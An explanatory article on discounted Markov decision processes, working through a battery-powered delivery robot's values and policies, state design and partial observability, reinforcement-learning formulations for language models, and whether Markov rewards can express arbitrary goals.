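# Discounted Markov decision processes: how planning agents are specified, solved and explained to people

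## What a discounted Markov decision process is

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. At each step the agent observes the state it is in and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, which is a number, and moves to a new state. The agent might be a robot, or a hospital that follows a treatment protocol. Its problem is hard because every action affects both the immediate reward and the rewards available later.

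In the discounted infinite-horizon version, the process has no final step, and each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by the same factor. This factor, usually written γ (gamma), is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives one step late and 8.1 if it arrives two steps late. One reason to discount is that it keeps an endless sum of rewards finite.

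### Origins

The model began as a way to think about factory equipment. In *A Markovian Decision Process*, Bellman (1957) considered a machine that makes items of one type. At each stage it may produce a good item, produce a defective one or break down, with probabilities that depend on its age. The machine has several possible sources of failure, and its operator must decide whether to inspect some of them, replace parts without inspecting them, or keep the machine running. Bellman described the machine's condition by recording, for each source of failure, how many items the machine has made since somebody last examined that source. The calculation uses nothing else about the machine's past. The task is to find the inspection and replacement policy with the lowest expected cost per item.

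In his 1957 paper, Bellman worked out the best total for N steps without a discount factor γ. He proved that, as N grows, this total grows in proportion to N, at a rate that does not depend on the starting state. The proof requires the system to be "interlinked", meaning roughly that it must not split into parts with no movement between them. Howard (1960) introduced policy iteration in *Dynamic Programming and Markov processes*, and it is still one of the standard ways to solve such problems.

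Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the model later. In the early 1980s, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton began to treat learning from reward as a general problem, with MDPs as its mathematical foundation, according to ACM (2025), the computing society that gave them its Turing Award. This was a considerable change of use, because Bellman had built his model for one task with an obvious cost. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, observed that the MDP had since become the predominant model in the field, yet nobody had established that it suits goals in general, such as the full range of human preferences.

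### The five parts, and a robot

Take a delivery robot that runs on a battery. At any step the robot is charged, low, or stranded somewhere with an empty battery. The whole of its world fits in four lines:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| charged | work | 4 | charged (probability 0.5) or low (0.5) |
| low | work | 4 | low (0.5) or stranded (0.5) |
| low | recharge | −1 | charged (1) |
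| stranded | wait | 0 | stranded (1) |

A charged robot can only work, so there is just one real decision here: what to do when the battery is low.

The delivery robot resembles one in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Their robot collects empty soda cans in an office and can search, wait or recharge. If its battery dies, it incurs a penalty of 3, and somebody rescues it so that it starts again with a full charge. The delivery robot isn't rescued, so it loses all its future earnings if it runs flat. The table contains no explicit penalty for running flat, so the calculation has to capture the penalty through those lost earnings.

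Formally, a discounted MDP is a tuple (an ordered list) of five things, (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S is the set of states, here {charged, low, stranded}.
- A is the set of actions, here {work, recharge, wait}, though not every action is available in every state.
- T is the transition function. T(s, a, s') is the probability of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, so T(low, work, stranded) = 0.5. For each available pair of state and action, these probabilities add up to 1.
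- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, so R(low, recharge) = −1.
- γ is the discount factor, here 0.9.

Textbooks differ over the details. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, lets the reward depend on the next state as well, adds a probability distribution for the starting state, and leaves γ out of the tuple because it belongs to the objective. Pitis treats the states, actions and transitions as one object, the environment, and adds a reward function and a discount factor to it. These differences don't change the mathematics much, but Pitis's division is useful because it separates how the world works from what somebody wants from it. Two owners of the same robot could agree on all the facts and still want different reward functions or discount factors.

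The word "Markov" refers to an assumption about T. The Markov property holds when the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. In symbols, writing s_t and a_t for the state and action at step t,

P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, …, s_0, a_0) = P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

For the robot, this means a low battery carries the same risk whether it became low a moment ago or three shifts ago. A real battery would probably not behave like that. Sutton and Barto recommend reading the Markov property as a restriction on the state, which should include any part of the past that matters for the future. Bellman's counts of items since the last inspection are an example.

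### Policies and returns

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. "Recharge when low" is a policy for the robot, and so is "when low, flip a coin". Grand-Clément starts from a much wider class, in which the choice may depend on the entire history of states and actions, and then narrows it. Markovian policies depend only on the present state and the time, and stationary policies depend only on the present state. Stationary deterministic policies, the simplest, always pick the same action in the same state.

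Simple policies have practical advantages. A policy that depends on history requires storing that history, and a randomised policy can be hard to explain. Grand-Clément gives a healthcare example in which the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments. A randomised policy would leave part of the treatment decision to a random number generator, and Grand-Clément asks, "how do you explain this to practitioners?" The robot has only one decision to make, so it has just two stationary deterministic policies: recharging when low and working when low.

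Once the agent follows some policy, the process produces a stream of rewards r_0, r_1, r_2 and so on. The return is the sum of all of them, each weighted by γ to the power of its delay:

G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + …

Suppose the robot starts charged, follows "recharge when low", and passes through the states charged, charged, low, charged. Its first four rewards are 4, 4, −1 and 4. At γ = 0.9 they contribute 4 + 3.6 − 0.81 + 2.92, or about 9.71, to the return, and every later reward has a weight of 0.66 or less. On another day the battery could run down at different times and give a different return, so the return is random even when the policy involves no randomness.

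It can't be arbitrarily large, though. Let R_max be the largest size of any reward, ignoring its sign. Then each term γ^t r_t has size at most γ^t R_max, so

|G| ≤ R_max (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …).

If x is the sum in brackets, then multiplying it by γ shifts every term one place along and removes the leading 1, so γx = x − 1 and x = 1/(1−γ). The size of the return therefore can never exceed R_max/(1−γ). The same bound holds for the average of many returns, and *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this version as a lemma.

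For the robot, R_max is 4, so the bound is 4/0.1 = 40. Only a robot that earned 4 at every step forever would reach it. No smaller general bound is possible, because a constant reward can reach this one. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the example of a reward of 1 at every step, which produces a return of 10 when γ = 0.9. The factor 1/(1−γ) is called the effective horizon and roughly measures how many steps ahead rewards still matter.

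The bound requires bounded rewards and γ < 1. Any finite table of rewards meets the first condition. Without the second, a steady reward of 1 adds up to infinity. The bound holds however the states connect, whereas Bellman's original theorem requires them to be interlinked. The delivery robot's states are not interlinked in his sense, because nothing leads out of "stranded". Without discounting, a careful robot that starts charged earns a total that keeps growing with the number of steps, while a stranded one earns nothing, so no single growth rate describes both. With discounting, the total from each starting state is finite.

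### State values and Q-values

That number is the state value. V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows a given policy, where "expected" means the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability:

V(s) = E[r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … | s_0 = s, and actions follow π].

The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Action a need not be the one the policy would have chosen, so Q-values are the natural tool for examining what would happen if the agent did something else in that state. The letter comes from Q-learning, an algorithm Chris Watkins published in 1989.

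Nobody has to average over infinitely many futures to find these numbers. Everything after the first reward in a return is itself a return, one step later and therefore multiplied by γ. So G = r_0 + γG', where G' is the return from the next state onwards. Taking averages on both sides gives the Bellman equation, here for a deterministic policy that picks action π(s) in state s:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ_{s'} T(s, π(s), s') V(s').

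The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. This gives one linear equation for each state, and for γ < 1 the equations have exactly one solution.

Now fix γ = 0.9 and the policy "recharge when low". A stranded robot earns nothing for ever, so V(stranded) = 0. That leaves two equations in two unknowns:

V(charged) = 4 + 0.9 [0.5 V(charged) + 0.5 V(low)]

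V(low) = −1 + 0.9 V(charged)

Substitute the second into the first:

V(charged) = 4 + 0.45 V(charged) + 0.45 [−1 + 0.9 V(charged)] = 3.55 + 0.855 V(charged)

So 0.145 V(charged) = 3.55, which gives V(charged) = 24.48. Putting this into the second equation gives V(low) = −1 + 22.03 = 21.03.

V(charged) = 24.48 is the average return over a great many runs that start with a full battery, provided the robot recharges whenever the battery is low. The return from any single run may differ. Because later rewards are discounted, 24.48 is also not the plain sum of the rewards the robot collects. Multiplying it by 1−γ gives 2.45, the constant reward per step that would produce the same return if the robot received it for ever. This is well below the 4 it earns on a working step because it spends some steps recharging.

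V(low) = 21.03 is the same average for runs that start with a low battery. The second equation explains the gap of 3.45 between the two states. Recharging subtracts 1 directly, and the other 2.45 comes from delaying all later rewards by one step, which takes a tenth off their value of 24.48.

What if the robot worked instead, just once, on a low battery? It would collect 4. Then, with probability 0.5, it would still be low and would go back to its usual policy from there, and with probability 0.5 it would be stranded:

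Q(low, work) = 4 + 0.9 [0.5 × 21.03 + 0.5 × 0] = 13.47

Recharging follows the policy, so Q(low, recharge) equals V(low), which is 21.03. A single risky shift therefore lowers the expected return by 7.57. Working earns 5 more in immediate reward (4 against −1), but the discounted future that follows is worth 12.57 less (9.47 against 22.03 after recharging). The designer specified no penalty for stranding the robot, but the equations include one implicitly because a stranded robot does no further work.

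Reward is easy to confuse with value, and Bista (2026) lists this mistake first among the practical pitfalls in *Reinforcement Learning*. Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a five-by-five grid, where the agent moves in a random direction at each step and γ is again 0.9. Leaving cell A gives a reward of 10, but A has a value of only 8.8 because the agent lands near the edge, where bumping into the wall gives a reward of −1. Cell B has a value of 5.3, more than the reward of 5 for leaving it, because the agent lands in a better place.

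The figure of 13.47 applies to a robot that works on a low battery once and never again. A second, subtler confusion is to apply it to a robot that does so every time. The value of a low battery is defined only once we specify what the robot will do next, and this robot follows a different policy, so its values are different. Its equation for the low state is V(low) = 4 + 0.45 V(low), which gives 7.27, and its value when charged is 13.22.

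An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Recharging when low has a value of 24.48 in the charged state and 21.03 in the low state, compared with 13.22 and 7.27 for the other policy, and both have a value of 0 in the stranded state. In a finite discounted MDP, policies that randomise or depend on the past can't improve on the best stationary deterministic policy, so "recharge when low" is optimal. Comparing every stationary deterministic policy is feasible here because there are only two. Twenty states with two actions each would allow more than a million, so practical algorithms use the Bellman equation to avoid comparing them all.

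### Planning and learning

The 4, the −1 and the 50% chance of stranding in that calculation all came from the table. Working out values or a policy from known transitions and rewards is called planning, and it can be done without the robot moving. Planning can still be hard. Sutton and Barto give the example of backgammon, whose rules are known but which has about 10^20 states, far too many to solve the equations exactly.

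In reinforcement learning, the agent lacks the table and has to learn from experience. According to ACM, standard MDP theory assumes the agent knows everything about the MDP, while reinforcement learning allows the environment and the rewards to be unknown. The underlying model is the same in both cases. The robot still has some true probability of stranding, and its states still have values, but these aren't known in advance.

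*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways for an agent to get experience. The agent may query a simulator about any state and action. It may learn while acting in the world, which forces it to balance trying things out against using what it already knows. Or it may have only a fixed set of past records. The paper also distinguishes model-free methods, which estimate values or a policy directly from the data, from model-based methods, which first estimate the transitions and rewards and then plan as if the estimates were exact.

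The second style returns to the equations above. Suppose the owner of a fleet has records of 200 shifts that began on a low battery, and 90 of them ended with a stranded robot. The estimated probability of stranding is 0.45 instead of the true 0.5. If the other estimates happen to be right, Q(low, work) is 14.41 instead of 13.47, still far below 21.03, so the policy doesn't change. Chen and colleagues report that model-based methods can make the best possible use of limited data in all three settings, whereas standard versions of Q-learning, which is model-free, fall short in some of them. They also warn that collecting data can be expensive or even high-stakes. In the fleet example, the owner lost 90 robots while collecting the data for the 0.45 estimate, whereas a planner who already had the table would have lost none.

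## Defining the states, actions and transitions

The fleet owner who counted 90 strandings in 200 shifts treated every shift on a low battery as the same kind of event. That was a modelling decision, and it could be wrong. A planner can't distinguish between situations that share a state, so the owner has to decide what the state includes before estimating anything.

A designer can test for the Markov property by checking whether information from the past, such as the previous state, improves the best prediction of the next state and reward that can be made from the present state and action. If it does, the state is incomplete. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that observes its current camera image but not its velocity. The same image can lead to different next states depending on how fast the robot is moving, and an earlier image would reveal the speed.

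A state can pass the test and still omit something that matters. If ice on the pavement came and went at random from one shift to the next, past records would not help predict it, and the model would treat it as chance. A sensor for ice would still let the robot make better decisions.

### A risk that grows with each trip

Suppose the delivery robot's first trip on a low battery strands it with probability 0.05, the second with probability 0.5, and any later trip with probability 0.95. Everything else in its table stays the same. Suppose also that the owner's records come from a cautious fleet, whose robots always recharge after one trip on a low battery. Every recorded trip is then a first trip, and one in twenty ended in a stranding. With a single "low" state, the owner enters 0.05 as the risk of every trip. A robot that always works on a low battery then appears to have the value

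V(low) = 4 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V(low), so V(low) = 27.59.

Under the same policy, V(charged) is 29.84, so recharging is worth −1 + 0.9 × 29.84 = 25.86. The optimal policy in the model is therefore never to recharge. In reality, that policy is worth only 9.03 from the first trip, 5.88 from the second and 4.19 from the third onwards. Collecting more records from the same fleet would not help, because 0.05 is the correct risk for the trips it makes. The test could not reveal the problem until some robot made a second trip. It would then do so immediately, because the risk is 0.05 if the previous state was "charged" and at least 0.5 if it was "low".

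The repair is to add a counter to the state, recording how many trips the robot has made since its battery became low. This splits "low" into three states, and solving the equations again gives these values:

| Trips already made on a low battery | Risk of the next trip | Value of working | Value of recharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 23.60 | 22.92 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14.32 | 22.92 |
| 2 or more | 0.95 | 5.03 | 22.92 |

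The best policy is to make one trip and then recharge, which gives a charged robot a value of 26.58. The cautious fleet already followed this policy, but an owner relying on the incomplete state would have abandoned it. The counter can stop at two because the risk stops growing there. A counter can also handle a reward that depends on history, such as a bonus for every third delivery.

### Looking for missing history in data

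Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a statistical procedure in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*. They start with a state that contains only the latest measurements and test whether the data contradict the Markov property. If so, they add the measurements and actions from one step earlier and test again, repeating this until the data no longer contradict the property.

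They tried this on eight weeks of data from six patients with type 1 diabetes. The state contained blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and exercise, and the action was an hourly insulin dose. The procedure stopped at four hours of history. They then learned a policy from half the patients for each history length from one to ten hours, and estimated its value on the other half. The estimated value was −90.82 with one hour of history, −59.59 with ten, and highest with four, at −52.57. Too much history makes the learned policy noisy, because more inputs have to be fitted to the same data. Six patients are few, nobody was treated with these policies, and eight hours scored nearly as well as four, at −54.85, so the evidence against using one hour is much stronger than the evidence for exactly four.

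Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much past observations improve prediction. The method first removes whatever a flexible model can predict from the current observation and action. The score is the fraction of the remaining prediction error that adding past observations eliminates. In CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, hiding the velocities raised the score from 0 to 0.42 and reduced a standard agent's reward from 500 to 43. Also giving the agent the two previous observations restored its reward to 500.

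A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. With the same velocities hidden, data from an agent that acted at random scored only 0.002. Separate experiments used sensor noise that carried over from step to step. In 8 of 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, the score fell as the carry-over increased. Mysore traced the drop to the first stage, which had fitted the noise and left nothing for the second stage to detect.

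### The cost of a richer state

A state that includes the entire history always passes the test, because there is nothing left to add, but every yes/no feature in the state doubles the number of possible states. With 20 such features, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 states. A full transition table for one action needs an entry for every pair of present and next states, or about 1.1 trillion entries.

A factored model avoids writing out that table by describing the state as a list of features and specifying how each feature's next value depends on the action and a few present features. For the robot, the chance of rain might depend only on whether it is raining now, and the next battery level on the present level and the rain. If there are 20 yes/no features and each depends on at most three present features, possibly including itself, then each feature needs at most 2³ = 8 probabilities per action,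 and the whole model needs at most 160 per action instead of 1.1 trillion. Multiplying the 20 feature probabilities gives the probability of a complete next state, provided the features change independently of one another once the present state and action are fixed.

The description is now small, but there are still 1,048,576 states, and their values rarely factor as neatly as the transitions do. Suppose the charger is upstairs, so recharging depends on the lift, and whether the lift works tomorrow depends on whether a technician is in the building today. The value of a low battery then depends on the technician too, although no single transition links the two. After enough steps, nearly every feature can affect the value of every other, so planners for factored models usually have to approximate.

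### When the agent cannot observe the state

So far the robot has known its state. Now give it an imperfect battery sensor. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an MDP, and adds a set of observations and the probability O(o | s) of observation o in state s. The agent keeps a belief b(s), the probability that it is in each state given everything it has observed and done. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

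b'(s') = O(o | s') Σ_s T(s, a, s') b(s) / P(o).

The sum gives the probability of each state s' after the action, before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by O(o | s') then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by P(o), the overall probability of the observation, makes the beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose that charged and low are equally likely after the prediction step, and a sensor that is right 80% of the time reads "low". The belief in low becomes

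0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

The robot can use this belief to choose between working and recharging. In this example, the original robot, with its constant risk of 0.5, may recharge in either state at the usual penalty. For simplicity, we assume that it will observe its true state from the next step on. Recharging is then worth 21.03 whatever the battery level, while working is worth 24.48 if the battery is charged and 13.47 if it is low. At a belief of 0.8 that the battery is low, working is worth 0.2 × 24.48 + 0.8 × 13.47 = 15.67, so the robot should recharge. Working is better only when the belief is below about 0.31. Without a reading, the belief is 0.5 and the robot should also recharge, but a reading of "charged" would lower the belief to 0.2 and make working the better choice.

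That simplification hides an important feature of POMDPs, that an action can be worth taking purely for information. Shi and colleagues used a standard example in which a tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, opening the other gives 10, and listening identifies the right door 70% of the time. Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is more than 100/110, or 91%, sure where the tiger is. Listening once makes the agent 70% sure, two results that agree make it 84% sure, and three make it 93% sure, so it should listen several times before opening a door.

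Adding a fixed number of past readings to the state doesn't fully solve this problem because, as Shi and colleagues point out, older readings carry more information about the hidden state. The belief solves it by summarising the whole history, and an ordinary MDP can use the belief as its state. However, there are infinitely many possible beliefs even when there are only two underlying states, so exact solutions are often infeasible. The belief also depends on the sensor model. If the sensor is really right only 60% of the time, the belief in low after that first reading should have been 0.6.

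### Language models as decision processes

The designer also has to decide what counts as one action, and for a language model there are several reasonable answers. The model writes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers who train it by reinforcement learning use three formulations:

| Formulation | State | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | The prompt and all text so far | The next token | The token joins the text |
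| Turn-level | The whole interaction so far, including the latest input | A complete response | The user, website or tool replies |
| Sequence-level (bandit) | The prompt | A complete response | The episode ends |

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the token-level version as the standard one. While the model is writing a single response, transitions are deterministic, and all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens. The state passes the Markov test because it contains the whole text. The number of possible states is enormous. With the 128,000-token vocabulary the paper gives for Llama 3, there are over 16 billion possible two-token continuations. Long conversations outgrow the available memory, so some systems cut off the oldest text or replace it with a summary. The shortened state can then fail the Markov test by leaving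 out a detail that matters later, just as the single "low" state left out the trip count.

The sequence-level version has one decision and no transitions to a further state. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that this suits training in which each episode is one prompt and one completion, since the completion does not determine the next prompt. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that the token-level objective is exactly the same in this case, provided the whole reward arrives with the last token and γ = 1, the usual setting for language models. The same policy is therefore best under both versions, but the choice between them matters for credit assignment, which means working out which decisions caused the outcome.

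*How Much, Then Where* (2026) divides this problem into two questions: how much credit each action in a long task deserves, and how to spread that credit over the action's tokens. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, avoids both. It samples several attempts at the same task, compares each attempt's final reward with the group's average, and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. If an agent shops sensibly for nine turns and orders the wrong size on the tenth, the nine sensible turns get the same credit as the mistake.

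Assigning credit more finely requires estimates of value. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. Within a single response, with no reward before the end and γ = 1, the Q-value of a token is the value of the text with that token added. If the expected final reward is 0.6 before a token and 0.3 after it, the token's advantage is −0.3. The advantages of all the tokens in a response add up to the final reward minus the initial estimate. Token-level training needs a second network, called a critic, to estimate these values at possibly thousands of positions. Turn-level training needs only one estimate per turn, but it gives every token in a response the same credit.

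Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, compared token-level and turn-level states using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a training method with a critic. They argue that token-level states make it harder for the critic to estimate values in long interactions, because the text grows by one token at a time within a response, but a whole block arrives from the environment between responses. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, repeated the comparison and added a method, also called VETTA, that combines both levels. The tasks were WebShop (a simulated shopping site), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and ScienceWorld (a set of text-based science tasks).

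| Experiment | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-level PPO | Both levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, average reward (Li and colleagues, 3B model) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | – |
| Sokoban, average reward (Li and colleagues, 7B model) | training collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 | – |
| Sokoban with sparse rewards, success rate (VETTA) | 28.7% | 35.4% | 78.1% | 84.9% |
| ScienceWorld, success rate (VETTA) | 38.1% | 40.6% | 50.7% | 52.2% |

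Turn-level training did better than token-level training in all four rows, and by a wide margin on Sokoban, where a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. But in the VETTA experiments, token-level PPO did slightly better on WebShop with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. None of the models in either paper had more than about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

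It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the level of credit itself, because turn-level PPO also limits the size of each update for a whole response instead of for each token. Chen, Yang and colleagues held that part of the method fixed in a further WebShop test. When the critic learned values at only one level, turn-level credit reached 68.0% success and token-level credit 44.8%. When the critic learned both kinds of value, token-level credit did better, at 67.4% compared with 59.8%. This suggests that much of the difficulty with token-level credit lies in training the critic.

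The way the levels are combined also affects performance. In the same test, adding a scaled token-level advantage directly to the turn-level one gave a success rate of only 55.0%. VETTA first subtracts the average token advantage within each response, so the turn-level estimate sets the response's average credit and the token-level estimates only redistribute credit among its tokens. This change alone raised the success rate to 72.8%.

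## Writing the goal as a reward

Every calculation so far has taken the robot's rewards as given, but somebody had to choose a reward of 4 for a working step and −1 for a recharge. That choice assumes that a number for each step can express what the owner wants. Richard Sutton made this assumption explicit in his reward hypothesis. It holds that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, which the agent receives at each step.

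Whether a reward function can express every goal depends on what counts as a goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) defined a goal as a ranking of histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and of lotteries, which produce different histories with known probabilities. The goal's owner prefers policy A to policy B if, from some number of steps onwards, she always prefers the lottery over histories that A produces to the one that B produces. A reward function expresses her goal if ranking policies by expected total reward, possibly discounted, gives the same order as her preferences.

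### Five conditions on preferences

Four of the conditions come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the owner prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same chance of the same third outcome doesn't change her preference between them. If she prefers ten deliveries to eight, she also prefers a coin flip between ten deliveries and a flat battery to a coin flip between eight and a flat battery.
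- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. This rules out infinitely bad outcomes. She must accept some chance of a stranding, however tiny, in exchange for an extra delivery.

Preferences satisfy these four conditions exactly when they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. Each step's reward can then be defined as the change in utility it brings. But this reward may depend on the whole history, while an MDP's reward must depend only on the current step.

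The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, supplies what is missing. Take a step t and two possible futures, A and B. Putting t in front of both futures must multiply the strength of the owner's preference between them by a factor γ(t), which depends on t but not on the futures. A ranking contains no strengths, so Bowling and colleagues expressed the condition through lotteries. Writing t·A for "t, then A" and ∼ for indifference, it is

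1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A.

Suppose t is a working step that earns 4, γ(t) is 0.9, and the two futures are worth 20 and 10. If t comes first, they are worth 22 and 13, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 to 9. The lottery on the left gives 22 with probability 10/19 and 10 with probability 9/19, an average of 16.3. The lottery on the right gives 13 with probability 10/19 and 20 with probability 9/19, also an average of 16.3.

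The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for every step t and history h,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where u is a utility function that represents the preferences. The main direction of the proof is short. Set the utility of the empty history to 0 and let r(t) be the utility of the step t alone. Now apply the fifth condition with A = h and B = the empty history. Taking utilities and multiplying through by 1+γ(t) gives u(t·h) + 0 = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

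This is the recursion behind the Bellman equation, except that the discount may vary by transition. A constant γ(t) below 1 gives the usual discounted return, γ(t) = 1 covers plain totals and average reward, and a discount of 0 can mark the end of an episode. The owner's preferences determine which of these applies, so a fixed discount of 0.9 is an extra restriction on them that the five conditions don't justify.

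Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had derived a similar recursion from an axiom that is easier to picture. Under this axiom, a shared past never changes the ranking of the futures that can follow it. The multiplier in their recursion can be any positive number, including one above 1. They needed a stronger axiom, additivity, to get a plain sum of rewards.

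### The Cliff Example

Pitis showed what a fixed discount can get wrong. An agent walks forever along a cliff on one of three parallel paths: high, middle or low. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The second column below gives the utilities Pitis assigned to seven plans, and the third gives their values in a three-state MDP with γ = 0.9.

| Plan | Utility | Value in the MDP |
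|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 | 100 |
| From the middle, jump at once | 80 | 80 |
| From the middle, walk one step, then jump | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, jump twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, walk one step, then jump twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 | −30 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | −20 |

The first five rows determine the rewards. Walking one step on the high path and then jumping is worth 60, and jumping at once is worth 70, so the step's reward must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step on the middle path is 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Repeating these steps forever gives −3/0.1 = −30 for the high path and −2/0.1 = −20 for the middle path, but both values are wrong and they rank the two paths in the wrong order.

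No other fixed discount helps. The two rewards are 60 − 70γ and 70 − 80γ, which differ by 10(1−γ). The value of an endless walk is the per-step reward divided by 1−γ, so the middle path is worth exactly 10 more than the high path, whatever γ is.

The utilities do fit a discount that varies. Pitis gave a solution in which it is 0.5 for a step on the high path, 0.875 for a step on the middle path and 0.9 for everything else. It is hard to say why anyone would care half as much about the future after one step on the high path, so the example is better evidence that such preferences are coherent than that people hold them. The limit to three states also matters, because a modeller could keep γ = 0.9 and the rewards from Pitis's solution by adding a fourth state in which nothing ever happens. She would have to pretend that each step along the high path leads there with probability 0.44, and each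 step along the middle path with probability 0.03. The model would give the right utilities, but its transition table would no longer describe the cliff.

Pitis derived the varying discount from seven axioms about prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy. Asymmetry and negative transitivity together require a consistent ranking, much as completeness and transitivity do above, and independence and continuity are the other two familiar conditions. The remaining three concern time:

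- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: what a policy would do in situations that never arise makes no difference.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for tomorrow the same way before and after it takes today's action.
- Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the utility of never switching as n grows.

Pitis used these to prove a Bellman equation with a reward R(s, a) and a positive discount Γ(s, a) for each state and action. Γ can exceed 1, provided that future rewards are still discounted in the long run. Suppose an agent trying to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle, where the best plan is worth 80. If each attempted step earns 25 and has Γ = 1.2, the utility of trying to stay is U = 25 + 1.2 (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), which gives 182.5. The utility is finite because the agent's chance of still being on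 the high path halves with each step, which outweighs the factor of 1.2.

Every MDP with a fixed discount satisfies the seven axioms, but the cliff utilities satisfy them as well, so the axioms don't imply a fixed discount. The fixed discount can still find the best policy. Let U* be the utility under the optimal policy, choose any γ below 1, and define the reward as

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ E[U*(s')].

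Adding the discounted next value back gives U*(s, a), so the optimal values of this "optimizing MDP" equal the true utilities and the optimal policy is the same. The third column of the table is an example, with the correct values of 70, 80 and 100 for the best plan from each path.

A reward that makes the right policy optimal can still rank the other policies wrongly. Suppose a planner only searches policies that avoid the low path. From the high path, the MDP gives −30 for staying and −20 for jumping to the middle and staying there, so the planner jumps. Under Pitis's varying discount, however, staying is worth 50 and jumping to the middle is worth −2. Real agents often fail to find the optimal policy, so a reward that is right only at the optimum may guide them poorly.

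### Goals that depend on the past

Suppose the delivery robot passes through two corridors and can keep left or right in each. The owner wants it to keep to the same side in both, but doesn't mind which side. No Markov reward makes exactly these two policies optimal. If "left, left" and "right, right" are both optimal, then left and right are both best actions in each corridor, so "left, right" is optimal too.

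Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, whether the task is given as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. One of their examples is "always move the same direction" on a grid. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition for a set of policies to be the optimal set for some Markov reward. The set must contain every policy that chooses from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state, and no others.

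These failures also occur in randomly chosen cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. More of the sets could be expressed when every acceptable policy only had to beat every unacceptable one, without the acceptable policies also having to be equally good.

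They also found an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists. For a given policy, the value of the starting state is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes a given action in a given state. Conditions such as "this policy must beat that one" are therefore linear in the unknown rewards, so a linear program, a standard method for solving such conditions, either finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist. The answer is specific to the environment. For example, a task may have a suitable reward in each of two buildings but no single reward that works in both.

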